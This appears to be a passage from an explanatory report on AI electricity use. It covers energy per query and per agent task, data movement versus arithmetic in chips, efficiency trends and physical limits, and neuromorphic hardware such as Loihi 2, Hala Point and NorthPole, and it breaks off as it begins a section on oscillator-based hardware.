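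A commercial service would probably use much less, because it could serve other users during those pauses. The measurements imply that the agent wrote about 51,000 tokens per task. The same server used 0.92 joules per token for batched chat, and at that rate the agent's tokens would have taken only 13 watt-hours. An agent would use more than that, because its long inputs take energy to read and leave room for fewer users in a batch. On a busy server, such a task would probably use somewhere between 13 watt-hours and the measured amount, which is a very wide range.

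An agent's design also affects how much energy it uses. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared set-ups of varying complexity on 15 combinations of software task and hardware. The set-up without an agent used the least energy in 11 combinations, and the set-up with several agents never used the least.

### From one query to total demand

Multiplying the energy used by a typical query by the number of queries underestimates the total. The total depends on the mean, but the typical figures above are mostly medians. A few long requests raise the mean a lot, which is why Google chose the median. It calculated the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that served the middle prompt, so a small group of prompts that used far more energy would not change the result.

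In a simulation by Oviedo and colleagues, the median query uses 0.31 watt-hours. At that rate, a billion queries would use 0.31 gigawatt-hours, but the simulated total is 0.73 gigawatt-hours. That total includes an extra 31% for uneven demand, spare machines and networking. Without this overhead, the mean is about 0.56 watt-hours per query. If a tenth of the queries are long, with a median of 5,000 output tokens, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, and the long queries account for about 60% of it.

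A count of prompts is also a poor measure of use. At chatbot rates, Hausfather's 1,138 prompts would have taken about 0.3 kilowatt-hours instead of 170. Some AI features run inside other software without a prompt from the user. Tokens are a better unit, but the energy per token varies with the model, context length and batch size, and providers publish too little to convert tokens into energy. Lower energy per query can also encourage people to ask for more, so even an accurate figure for today's query would not be enough to predict how much electricity AI will need.

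## Where does the energy go in conventional AI hardware, and how fast is it improving?

Most of the electricity in an AI data centre goes to moving data, running supporting equipment and removing heat. The circuits that multiply and add probably use less than a tenth of it. Chips still complete 30 to 40% more operations per joule each year. Physical limits would allow that to continue for well over a decade, though the industry's roadmap for transistors is much less encouraging.

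### One multiplication, step by step

Each multiply-accumulate operation multiplies a parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. If a chip stored none of these values locally, it would have to read the parameter, input and old total from off-chip memory and write the new total back, which is four memory accesses per operation.

*Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) lists the energy used by each operation on chips made with a 45-nanometre process, which dates from around 2008. Moving a 16-bit number to or from DRAM, the separate memory chips that hold a large model's parameters, takes 640 picojoules. Multiplying takes 0.62 picojoules and adding takes 0.18. A multiplication and an addition that required four such transfers would therefore use 2,560 picojoules for memory access and 0.8 for arithmetic, or 0.03% of the total.

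Sending data to a memory chip takes more energy than sending it to a neighbouring transistor, mainly because of the distance. A chip sends a bit by charging a wire, and a longer wire takes more energy to charge. Neighbouring transistors are about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre apart, while the path to a memory chip is many thousands of times longer.

Chips therefore keep copies of numbers in small memories close to the arithmetic circuits. In the same 45-nanometre process, reading a 16-bit number takes 11 picojoules from a 64-kilobyte on-chip memory but only 0.12 picojoules from a register, which stores a few numbers right beside the multiplier. Reading more bits at once also reduces the energy per number. According to *A Construction Kit for Efficient Low Power Neural Network Accelerator Designs* (2021), an 8-kilobyte memory uses 3.2 picojoules per 16-bit number when the chip reads 64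 bits at a time, and 1.3 when it reads 512. *Dark Memory* gives 8 picojoules for a memory of that size, so these figures are accurate only to within a factor of a few.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects figures for newer chips from several sources, and the figures span more than one process generation. It gives about 5 picojoules per bit for reading DRAM and 0.6 picojoules per bit for moving data across a chip. The table converts these to energy per 16-bit number.

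| Step | 45-nanometre chip, picojoules | Newer chips, picojoules |
|---|---|---|
| Read from off-chip memory | 640 | about 80 |
| Carry across the chip | not listed | about 10 |
| Read from 64 kB of on-chip memory | 11 | not listed |
| Read from a register | 0.12 | not listed |
| Multiply | 0.62 (integer) | about 0.15 (floating-point operation) |
| Add | 0.18 (integer) | about 0.15 (floating-point operation) |

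Between the 45- and 7-nanometre processes, the energy needed to access on-chip memory also fell less than the energy needed for a calculation, according to *PokeBNN* (2021).

In practice, a chip avoids most of these trips by reusing the data it has fetched. It also keeps the running total in a register until the weighted sum is finished, so it writes back one result for thousands of multiplications. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, needs 3 billion DRAM accesses per image without reuse and 61 million with the best possible reuse. AlexNet has about 61 million parameters, and the chip still has to fetch each one once. To reduce the accesses per image further, it must process several images in a batch.

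By the newer figures, fetching a 16-bit parameter and carrying it across the chip takes about 90 picojoules, while a multiply-accumulate takes about 0.3. The chip must therefore use the parameter about 300 times per fetch before the arithmetic takes as much energy as the fetch. Roughly the same amount of reuse keeps an H100's arithmetic units busy, because it can perform about 295 multiply-accumulates in the time it takes to read one 16-bit parameter. Training and prefill easily exceed this level of reuse, but a chip generating one answer at a time uses each parameter only once per fetch, so the fetch takes about 300 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

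This explains why engineers disagree about whether arithmetic or data movement uses more energy. *Energy awareness in low precision neural networks* (2022) argues that arithmetic often uses more in modern accelerators because they reuse data so heavily. That is plausible for training, but the paper's claim that computing uses 48 to 9,677 times as much energy as data movement is much less convincing. It relies on measurements of at least 6,000 picojoules for a single GPU addition instruction, tens of thousands of times what an adder needs. The measurements presumably include the energy used by many threads running the instruction at once and by the circuits that fetch and schedule it.

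### What the rest of the data centre uses

Epoch AI estimates that GPUs take about 40% of an AI data centre's power. It starts from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 servers and multiplies the GPUs' power by 1.53 to account for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for other computing equipment and by 1.4 for the building. These factors multiply to 2.44, so a site needs about 2,440 watts to run GPUs that draw 1,000 watts.

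| Component | Watts per 1,000 watts of GPUs | Share of the site's power |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, including their memory | 1,000 | 41% |
| Ordinary processors, links and storage in the server | 530 | 22% |
| Switches between servers, management machines | 210 | 9% |
| Cooling, power losses, lighting | 700 | 29% |

These shares describe a site at peak load and add up to 101% because of rounding. The factor of 1.4 for the building is the average of two industry estimates, 1.35 and 1.44, and some types of chiller use twice as much power as others. Averaged over a year, cooling usually takes less power than at peak load. In Google's measurement of Gemini, cooling and power conversion added only about 9% to the machines' energy use. The peak figure suits sizing a grid connection, but it would overstate the electricity bill.

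Only a small part of the GPUs' 41% goes to arithmetic. The H100 is rated at 0.7 picojoules per operation, of which the calculation itself uses roughly 0.15. The rest goes to memory, wires, clocks and control circuits. Arithmetic therefore uses only about 9% of the site's power even when every chip runs at full speed, so a chip that only reduced the energy used for multiplication would barely change the total.

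### Where the yearly gains come from

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs had doubled every two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. Recent Nvidia chips fit the lower rate better. The B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, or 32% more each year. Over ten years, improving by 40% a year would make chips 29 times as efficient, while 30% a year would make them 14 times as efficient.

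Smaller transistors have improved efficiency through lower voltages and shorter wires. Changing the shape of transistors also helped, by reducing the current they leak when idle. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of an older, flat design, as many as an H100 has, would waste about 520 watts through leakage. Fin-shaped transistors, which became popular in the 2010s, reduce this to about 0.01 watts. Wires have been harder to improve, and the charge needed per centimetre of wire at a given voltage hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. The efficiency of computers in general doubled every 1.5 years until 2000, but only every 2.7 years afterwards.

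Shorter number formats have also made AI chips more efficient. An 8-bit number takes half as much energy to move as a 16-bit one, and the circuit that multiplies it needs about a quarter as many transistors. In practice, halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, four times its 16-bit rating. This source of improvement is nearly exhausted, because common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further.

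Specialised units save energy by sharing control circuits. An ordinary processor fetches and decodes an instruction for every few calculations, while a tensor core, the part of a GPU that multiplies small matrices, performs many with one instruction. Some overhead could still be removed. Ho and colleagues count about 148,000 transistors in the H100 for each 16-bit operation it can complete in a clock cycle, compared with around 4,800 in a bare 16-bit multiplier. Even if only a third of the H100's transistors serve 16-bit operations, that is still about ten times as many per operation as the bare multiplier needs.

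Memory bandwidth has grown from 3.35 trillion bytes per second on Nvidia's H100 to 8 trillion on the B200, and Nvidia says its newer Rubin GPU reaches 22 trillion. Higher bandwidth saves energy because the rest of the chip spends less time waiting for data, and it draws power even while it waits. Higher bandwidth does not reduce the energy needed to move each bit. At 5 picojoules per bit, memory traffic at full speed would take about 134 watts on an H100 and 880 watts on a Rubin, so further growth depends on memory that uses less energy per bit.

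These efficiency gains have not reduced total energy consumption. Epoch AI reports that computation per dollar has improved at about the same rate as computation per watt. A dollar's worth of chips therefore draws roughly as much power as before, and spending on chips keeps rising.

### Current chips at equal precision

| Chip | 16-bit operations per joule | Picojoules per operation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
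| Nvidia H100 | 1.4 trillion | 0.71 | Ho and colleagues |
| Meta MTIA | 2.1 trillion | 0.48 | Epoch AI |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.25 trillion | 0.44 | Patel and Singh |
| Google Ironwood | 3.8 trillion | 0.26 | Patel and Singh |

All four figures are ratings, and Ironwood's lead depends on the rough estimate that it draws 600 watts. If it drew 1,000 watts, it would only match the B200. At 4 bits the B200 reaches 9 trillion operations per joule.

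Rubin is rated at up to 50,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, assuming sparsity. The B200's rating doubles to 18,000 trillion on the same assumption, so Rubin is about 2.8 times as fast. Rubin would use less energy per operation than the B200 if its power rating is below about 2,800 watts.

### More agents from the same arithmetic

Operations per joule leave out some of the recent progress. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026) that the agent-running capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their peak speed on 8-bit numbers grew only 2.6-fold.

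The larger number comes from Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at the same time. According to a Russian trade-press report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), it assumes that the model has 262,000 tokens in its cache and processes about 1,000 new ones per request. This requires memory for the cache, bandwidth to read it and fast links between chips, so a GPU with more of these can serve more agents without doing arithmetic any faster. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and the newer B300, made up 50% of peak computing capacity by mid-2026 but 73% of agent capacity.

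Both growth rates include the effect of installing more chips, so neither directly measures efficiency. If power capacity roughly doubled over the same year, in line with the trend Ostrovsky reports for data centres, 8-bit computing per watt rose about 1.3-fold and agent capacity per watt about 2.3-fold.

The faster rate may not last. By the index, a GB300 (the server version of the B300) has eight times the capacity of an H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory), but the next step, to the Rubin-based VR200, is only a 2.2-fold gain per GPU. The index is also calculated, not measured. Its 90% range for yearly growth, 4.2 to 5.1, covers uncertainty about shipments but not about software. When Epoch AI checked the index with the language model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput.

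Nvidia's own numbers are much higher. A benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt of measured power. Nvidia reports that the GB300 serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 on this benchmark. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that Nvidia measured up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on Rubin systems, although Nvidia promises up to 10 times Blackwell's in its technical description of the Rubin GPU.

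The required answer speed probably explains much of the difference. When users need answers at close to an older system's top speed, that system can serve very few of them at once, so the newer system's advantage is very large. At slower speeds, both systems can process large batches of requests, and the gap narrows. "Up to 30 times" is therefore a best case, and Li's smaller ratio is a safer guide to ordinary use.

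### How much room physics leaves

Erasing a bit has a minimum energy cost. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it has one known value. The lost information has to go somewhere, and it leaves as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived the minimum:

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, the result is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which leaves out the factor ln 2, but this is small next to the uncertainty in their other inputs.)

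A 16-bit operation at 0.15 picojoules uses about 50 million times Landauer's bound, but the potential for improvement is far smaller than that. A multiplier has thousands of transistors, many of which switch and lose their stored energy in each calculation. Each transistor also needs much more energy than the bound, because random thermal motion would constantly flip a bit held with so little energy. Ho and colleagues put the lowest practical energy of a switch at 10 to 350 times Landauer's bound.

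Charging wires takes even more energy, in proportion to their length and to the square of the voltage. Ho and colleagues' values for current chips, about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor and 0.7 volts, give roughly 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or 8,000 times the bound.

To estimate a more realistic limit, the researchers set a range for each quantity in an ideal chip, allowing 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation, wires of 12.5 to 190 nanometres and voltages of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They then drew values at random from these ranges many times, which gave a central result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Assuming that a multiplication's energy grows with the square of the number's length, they converted this to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule and concluded that chips could become about 207 times as efficient as an H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the true figure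 could easily be 40 or 1,000.

Efficiency can still improve about 130-fold over the B200 at 16 bits. At 4 bits it can improve about 520-fold, because real chips gain less from short numbers than the square rule predicts. At 30 to 40% a year from the B200's release in 2024, a 130-fold improvement would take until about 2038 to 2043.

Manufacturers may not get that far on this schedule. In the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, transistor spacing shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, the supply voltage is 0.6 volts, and the wires' charge per centimetre does not improve. On those assumptions, the energy to charge one transistor's wire would fall by only about 40%. Most of any larger gain would have to come from designs that switch fewer transistors per operation.

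The estimate also counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. Fetching a 4-bit parameter from today's DRAM takes about 20 picojoules, nearly 50,000 times the energy of the two ideal operations that would use it. A chip that reached this limit and served one user at a time would therefore spend almost all its energy on memory. Ho and colleagues exclude chips that compute inside their memory, as well as analogue, optical and reversible ones, so their limit does not apply to most of the alternatives to conventional hardware.

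## How much energy do neuromorphic chips save?

On small tasks with one input at a time, neuromorphic chips have used 100 to 1,000 times less energy than conventional processors. The saving shrinks, and often reverses, when the conventional chip can process many inputs together. It is also much smaller for language models. In one test, Intel's Loihi 2 used about half as much energy to generate a token as a small Nvidia board. A large GPU serving many users at once probably uses less energy per token than either.

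### When spikes save energy

In an ordinary neural network, every neuron passes a number to the next layer at each step, and the chip normally performs a multiply-accumulate for every connection, even if the number is zero. In a spiking network, a simple spike has no size, so the receiving neuron only adds the connection's weight to its running total. An event-driven chip performs this addition, and the memory access it needs, only when a spike arrives.

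The spiking version uses less energy if:

spike events × energy per event < multiply-accumulates avoided × energy per multiply-accumulate

A spiking network with the same connections as a conventional one uses less energy only if its average number of spikes per input is lower than the energy of one multiply-accumulate divided by the energy of one spike event.

In the 45-nanometre process from the previous section, an addition takes 0.18 picojoules and a multiply-accumulate 0.80. Counting only arithmetic, a spiking network would break even with a conventional one at 4.4 spikes per input. But each spike also requires reading a parameter, which takes 11 picojoules from 64 kilobytes of on-chip memory and brings the total to about 11.2. A conventional chip that reuses its parameters heavily can read them from a register, so each multiply-accumulate takes only 0.92 picojoules in total. The spiking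 chip then breaks even at 0.08 spikes per input, so to avoid using more energy than the conventional chip, it can have no more than about one neuron in twelve fire.

The table applies these figures to a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which has a million connections. A microjoule is a millionth of a joule.

| Spikes per input | Spiking chip | Compared with a conventional chip that reuses parameters (0.92 microjoules) | Compared with one that fetches each parameter from off-chip memory (641 microjoules) |
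|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 microjoules | 8 times less | 5,700 times less |
| 0.1 | 1.1 microjoules | 1.2 times more | 570 times less |
| 1 | 11 microjoules | 12 times more | 57 times less |
| 10 | 112 microjoules | 120 times more | 6 times less |

Actual savings are smaller than those in the last column, because real chips also use energy to update their neurons and to stay switched on, and a small network may fit in a GPU's on-chip memory. The column still shows why a neuromorphic chip can be so efficient when it processes one input at a time. Most of the saving in that case comes from storing the parameters close to where they are used, which a chip without spikes could also do.

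Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has argued that spikes are a wasteful way to represent numbers in digital circuits, which use energy mainly when a wire switches. Sending the number 100 as a count takes 100 pulses, each of which switches a wire on and off. Sending it in binary takes seven wires that switch at most once each. Loihi 2 largely avoids this problem. *Efficient Video and Audio processing with Loihi 2* (Shrestha, Timcheck and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single spike can carry an integer of up to 24 bits at an insignificant extra energy cost. A chip like this computes with ordinary numbers and saves energy by skipping the zeros.

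Spikes are of little use on hardware that cannot skip silent neurons. In a test reported in *SymbolicLight V1* (2026), a spiking language model with 194 million parameters used an estimated 2,848 millijoules (thousandths of a joule) per token on an ordinary Nvidia GPU, while a conventional GPT-2 model of similar size used 905. The spiking model drew less power but used more energy per token because it ran at a quarter of the speed.

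### Where the 100-fold and 1,000-fold figures come from

When Intel announced Hala Point in 2024, it claimed that Loihi-based systems could use 100 times less energy than conventional processors. One of the two papers it cited was by Shrestha and colleagues, who tested a network that estimates a car's steering angle from dashboard video. Successive frames are very similar, so each neuron sent only changes above a threshold, a method called sigma-delta coding. This cut the number of connections the chip had to process by a factor of 12.

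Loihi 2 used 0.09 millijoules per frame to estimate steering for a car, while a Jetson Orin Nano, Nvidia's small computer for robots and cameras, used 13.72 when processing one frame at a time. That is a 150-fold saving, but the Loihi 2 frames were already stored on the chip. When they came from outside, software limited the chip to 137 frames per second, and standby power raised its energy use to 1.26 millijoules per frame. The saving was then 11-fold, or 4-fold if the Jetson processed 16 frames together. A moving car can't wait for 16 frames, so 11-fold is the better figure for driving, although faster input software could raise it. Loihi 2's steering estimates were also less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.035 compared with the Jetson's 0.025.

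The two power measurements don't always cover the same equipment. *Sigma-Delta Neural Network Conversion on Loihi 2* (2025) counts only the chip's power for Loihi 2 but the power of the whole system-on-chip for a Jetson, to be consistent with Intel's comparisons.

The paper by Shrestha and colleagues is also the source of a claimed 1,500-fold energy saving. A bank of 200 resonate-and-fire neurons split an audio signal into its frequencies using 0.34 millijoules, compared with 540 millijoules on an Intel Core i9 processor. The Core i9 recalculated a window of 200 samples each time a new sample arrived, while each neuron only updated its running oscillation. An ordinary processor could use a similar shortcut, so part of the saving probably comes from the method rather than the chip. The neurons' output also matched the original signal slightly less well.

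Meyer, Weidel and colleagues (2024), in *A Diagonal Structured State Space Model on Loihi 2*, reported a 1,000-fold energy saving for a network with 265,000 parameters that classifies small images one pixel at a time. At batch size 1, Loihi 2 used 0.016 millijoules per pixel and a Jetson Orin Nano used 16.1, though the researchers had not fully optimised the Jetson version. Few applications need a new answer after every pixel. When the whole image was available and the Jetson processed 64 images together, it used 0.96 millijoules per image, about one-eleventh of the 10.4 that Loihi 2 used.

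Removing noise from live speech is a more realistic use of a chip that handles one input at a time. Pierro, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity*, reported that Loihi 2 used 149 times less energy than the Jetson on this task when the chips processed stored audio as fast as they could. In a live call, a new piece of audio arrives every 8 milliseconds, and Loihi 2 needs only 0.076 milliseconds to process it. The chip has to stay switched on in between, so its energy use per piece rises from 13 microjoules to 1,128. By these figures, about four-fifths of the power it draws when busy is static power, which it also draws when idle, so an event-driven chip like this can use most of its energy waiting for input.

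For live audio, the Jetson would use an estimated 36,528 microjoules per piece, 32 times as much as Loihi 2. Processing ten pieces together would reduce that to about 3 times as much, but the first piece would have to wait 72 milliseconds for the last, longer than the 40 milliseconds the researchers consider acceptable. When processing 256 recordings offline, the Jetson used 1/32 as much energy as Loihi 2.

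Neuromorphic chips can also save a lot of energy during training when the task is tiny. In *All On-Board* (2026), Loihi 2 learned to balance a pole on a simulated cart using over 1,000 times less energy than an Intel Core i7 processor for equivalent training success. It drew 600 times less power and made each update 2.8 times as fast, though fewer of its training runs succeeded.

| Claimed saving | Task | Conventional chip | Batch size | Under other conditions |
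|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150-fold (Shrestha and colleagues) | Steering from video | Jetson Orin Nano | 1 | 11-fold with frames from outside, 4-fold at batch size 16 |
| 1,500-fold (Shrestha and colleagues) | Frequency analysis | Core i9 | Not stated | Not tested |
| 1,000-fold (Meyer and colleagues) | Images, pixel by pixel | Jetson Orin Nano | 1 | Jetson uses 11 times less at batch size 64 |
| 149-fold (Pierro and colleagues) | Speech denoising | Jetson Orin Nano | 1 | 32-fold for live audio; Jetson uses 32 times less at batch size 256 |
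| Over 1,000-fold (*All On-Board*) | Learning to balance a pole | Core i7 | Not stated | Similar saving reported against a V100S GPU |

Some spiking networks run inefficiently on GPUs even in batches. *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* (2025) tested speech classification with networks whose connections delay spikes by different amounts of time. Adding delays increased the Jetson's energy use about sixfold, because the stored spikes took up memory and batches had to be much smaller. Energy use barely changed on Loihi 2, which has built-in support for delays.

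### Hala Point's 15 TOPS/W

Intel lists a top speed of 20 petaops, or 20,000 trillion operations per second (TOPS), and a maximum power of 2,600 watts for Hala Point. Dividing the speed by the power gives 7.7 TOPS/W, about half the 15 TOPS/W that Intel claims. Both figures can be correct if the machine drew less than its maximum power during the efficiency test. At the claimed efficiency, 20 petaops would take about 1,330 watts. Intel did not publish the power it measured or say whether that measurement included the machine's roughly 2,300 ordinary processors.

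The operation count matters more. Hala Point's capacity is only 0.76 petaops, so the 20 petaops must include work that the sparse test network skipped. That network kept a tenth of its connections and had a tenth of its neurons active, so it needed only about one operation in a hundred, or 0.2 petaops. If Intel had counted only one of the two kinds of skipped work, the machine would have had to perform 2 petaops, which is more than it can do. Intel therefore almost certainly counted both, and the efficiency for operations performed is about 0.15 TOPS/W.

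At full capacity and maximum power, Hala Point uses about 6.8 picojoules per connection. Google's Ironwood is rated at about 0.26 picojoules per 8-bit multiply-accumulate, so Hala Point has to skip about 96% of a network's connections to match Ironwood.

A conventional chip usually doesn't need all the skipped operations to get an equally good result, so counting them is unfair. Pierro and colleagues removed 90% of the connections in their speech networks and made many of the neurons silent, but then had to widen the network to recover the lost quality. At equal quality, the sparse network needed half as much computation as a smaller ordinary one. Intel's test could not show any loss of quality because its input was random noise.

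### Language models on Loihi 2

The network in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* has 370 million parameters and needs no matrix multiplication. Nearly all its parameters are –1, 0 or 1 times a common factor, so the chip can add, subtract or skip each input. The network also uses a fixed-size memory instead of the growing KV cache of a transformer, the usual design for language models, so its energy per token doesn't rise as the text gets longer.

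The researchers spread the network's 24 blocks over 24 Loihi 2 chips and compared the network with two transformers, of 400 and 500 million parameters, running on a Jetson Orin Nano. All the systems handled one request at a time.

| System | Generating a token | Reading a prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 370 million parameters | 405 millijoules | 3.7 millijoules |
| Jetson, 400 million parameters | 719–1,200 millijoules | 6.8–11.7 millijoules |
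| Jetson, 500 million parameters | 785–1,200 millijoules | 4.4–17.9 millijoules |

The ranges cover texts of 500 to 16,000 tokens. Loihi 2 used roughly half as much energy per generated token as the Jetson at its best and a third as much on the longest texts, and was up to three times as fast. On a single H100, the same 370-million-parameter network used about 10,000 millijoules per generated token, mostly because running one small model on a large GPU is inefficient. The H100 needed only 0.9 millijoules per token to read a 16,000-token prompt, because it could work in parallel.

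The Loihi 2 network used less energy but was less accurate, averaging 39.6% on six language tests, compared with 51.1% for the 500-million-parameter transformer. The researchers also left out the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back, which would take about seven more chips.

Neuromorphic chips compare much less favorably with GPUs that process large batches. An H100 needs only about 60 millijoules to generate a token with Llama 3.1 8B after 1,000 tokens of text, according to the formula of Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues. That figure counts only the GPU and implies many users at once, but the model is over 20 times as large as the one on Loihi 2.

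In a follow-up, *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the network to set many more of its activations to zero. Each layer learned a threshold below which a value counts as zero, and a penalty during training pushed values below it. This removed 80% of the multiply-accumulates the chips would have to perform, while the average score on reasoning tests fell from 41.9% to 39.7%.

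The researchers did not run the sparse network on Loihi 2. They projected its speed from the earlier measurements:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × share of nonzero messages between chips) × 1 ÷ share of multiply-accumulates remaining

With 67% of messages nonzero and 20% of multiply-accumulates remaining, the speedup is about 5.4-fold. If the chips' power stays the same, energy per token falls from 405 to 75 millijoules, roughly a tenth of what the Jetson uses. The paper's most prominent figures, 37 times the speed and one-sixteenth of the energy of a transformer on the Jetson, are for reading a 500-token prompt, which the Jetson does inefficiently. With an 8,000-token prompt, the projected energy saving is 4-fold.

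The researchers had earlier tested one block on one chip and estimated that the same full network would use 59 millijoules per generated token, but they measured 405 when they ran all 24 blocks on 24 chips. The new projection starts from that measurement, so it includes the energy use that the old one missed. It still assumes that each block's running time shrinks in proportion to its number of multiply-accumulates, although some steps, such as synchronising the cores, will probably take as long as before.

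*Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites energy savings of up to 10-fold for language models on Loihi 2 compared with small GPUs. In August 2026, Richter and colleagues, including two of the original researchers, still used 405 millijoules as the measured figure.

### NorthPole

IBM's NorthPole keeps memory beside its computing units but doesn't use spikes. Each of its 256 cores multiplies ordinary low-precision numbers by parameters from its own memory. The chip has 224 megabytes of memory, and a model's parameters and KV cache must fit in it or be divided among several chips. The Next Platform reports that NorthPole processes 25 times as many images per joule as Nvidia's V100, an older GPU with a similar transistor count and manufacturing process.

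IBM's language-model results depend heavily on how fast each user needs an answer. In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (2024), Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues ran a 3-billion-parameter model on 16 cards. The cards drew 672 watts and produced 28,356 tokens per second for 28 users, which is 24 millijoules per token.

| Chip | Users at once | Time between tokens | Tokens per joule |
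|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole (16 cards) | 28 | 1.0 ms | 42.2 |
| H100 | 1 | 2.5 ms | 0.58 |
| H100 | 16 | 4.8 ms | 4.8 |
| L4 | 64 | 46 ms | 19.2 |

IBM's headline figure, a 72.7-fold energy saving, comes from comparing NorthPole serving 28 users with an H100 serving one. Compared with Nvidia's low-power L4 running a large batch, NorthPole's saving is 2.2-fold, although the L4's users wait 46 times as long for each token. The researchers could not measure the GPUs' power at each batch size, so they used one figure for all batch sizes, which probably makes the H100 look less efficient than it is with a single user. However, NorthPole's transistors are several generations older than the GPUs', and a newer version should use less energy.

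A year later, IBM measured the power of whole servers. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on 84 cards in six servers, which together drew 10.0 kilowatts. The system produced 9,552 tokens per second across 28 users, including the time to read prompts, so each token took about 1.05 joules.

Luo and colleagues' Blackwell server used slightly less energy than NorthPole, 0.92 joules per token for batched chat, while running a model more than three times as large. The same H100 formula gives about 0.1 joules per token for Llama 3.1 8B with prompts and answers of the same length. Multiplying that by 2.5 to cover the rest of the data centre still gives only a quarter of NorthPole's figure. But NorthPole gives each user a new token every 2.8 milliseconds, and a GPU running large batches usually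 takes much longer.

NorthPole's efficiency fell so much partly because the later measurement includes the servers, each of which draws 615 watts when idle. The cards were also idle more of the time. Each card processes one user's token at a time and then passes it to the next card, so 28 users can keep only about a third of the 84 cards busy. More users would keep more cards busy, but the cards have no memory left for those users' caches. The whole system can hold about 57,000 tokens of text at once, fewer than the 68,000 in the median call from GitHub's Copilot agent.

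### Simulated brains and the brain's 20 watts

GPUs have done well even at simulating nerve cells, which should be the ideal job for a neuromorphic machine. The University of Manchester's SpiNNaker machine connects many simple processor cores through a network designed to carry spikes. *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions* (Knight and Nowotny, 2018) simulated a small patch of cortex with about 77,000 neurons and 0.3 billion connections. The GPUs used up to 14 times less energy than earlier runs on SpiNNaker, and a single V100 was faster. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Rhodes and colleagues, 2020) later divided the work among SpiNNaker's cores more efficiently. The machine then ran the model in real time and used about as much energy as a GPU, despite its much older transistors.

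Current neuromorphic chips are far less efficient than the human brain, which supporters of the technology often cite because it runs on about 20 watts. Hala Point supports up to 128 billion connections, and the brain has at least 100 trillion, so matching that number would take almost 800 of these machines and 2 megawatts. Intel says that Hala Point can run its neurons 20 times as fast as a human brain. Even if the power is divided by 20 to account for that speed, the machines would need about 5,000 times as much as the brain, and their neurons would be far simpler.

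Whether the brain uses less energy than a language model depends on the task. A person speaks about 150 words a minute, or roughly 200 tokens, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per token. That is more than six times the energy per token that Luo and colleagues' server used for batched chat, although the brain also sees, hears and controls a body while it talks.

The brain uses far less energy to learn than a large AI model does. It uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years, while training Grok 4 took an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours, nearly 90,000 times as much. But a trained model can be copied to serve millions of people, while each person has to learn from the beginning.

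The brain uses little power for several reasons, and chip designers have copied only some of them. Its neurons fire rarely, and the connections that store what it has learned also do the computing. Loihi 2 imitates both features. But the brain also works slowly, using chemical and analogue signals in a dense three-dimensional network. Loihi 2 is a digital chip, and most of the power it draws when busy is static power, which it would draw even with no spikes to process.

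## How much energy could oscillator-based hardware save?

Nobody has yet published a measurement of the energy an oscillator chip uses to run a modern AI model. Projections for small image tasks range from about 0.07 to 23 microjoules per result, far less than a GPU usually needs. But the lowest figures exclude the energy used by much of the machine, and estimates for the connections between oscillators differ by a factor of thousands. Working oscillator chips have mainly solved optimisation problems with a few dozen to about 2,000 variables.

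### From two metronomes to an equation

Two metronomes on the same table influence each other because each one's swing shakes the table slightly. They may end up swinging in sync or in opposite directions, depending on how the table couples them (Unconventional AI, *Introducing Un-0*, 2026). An oscillator chip replaces the metronomes with small circuits whose voltages rise and fall, and the table with adjustable electrical connections.

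The usual description of such a network is the Kuramoto equation:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

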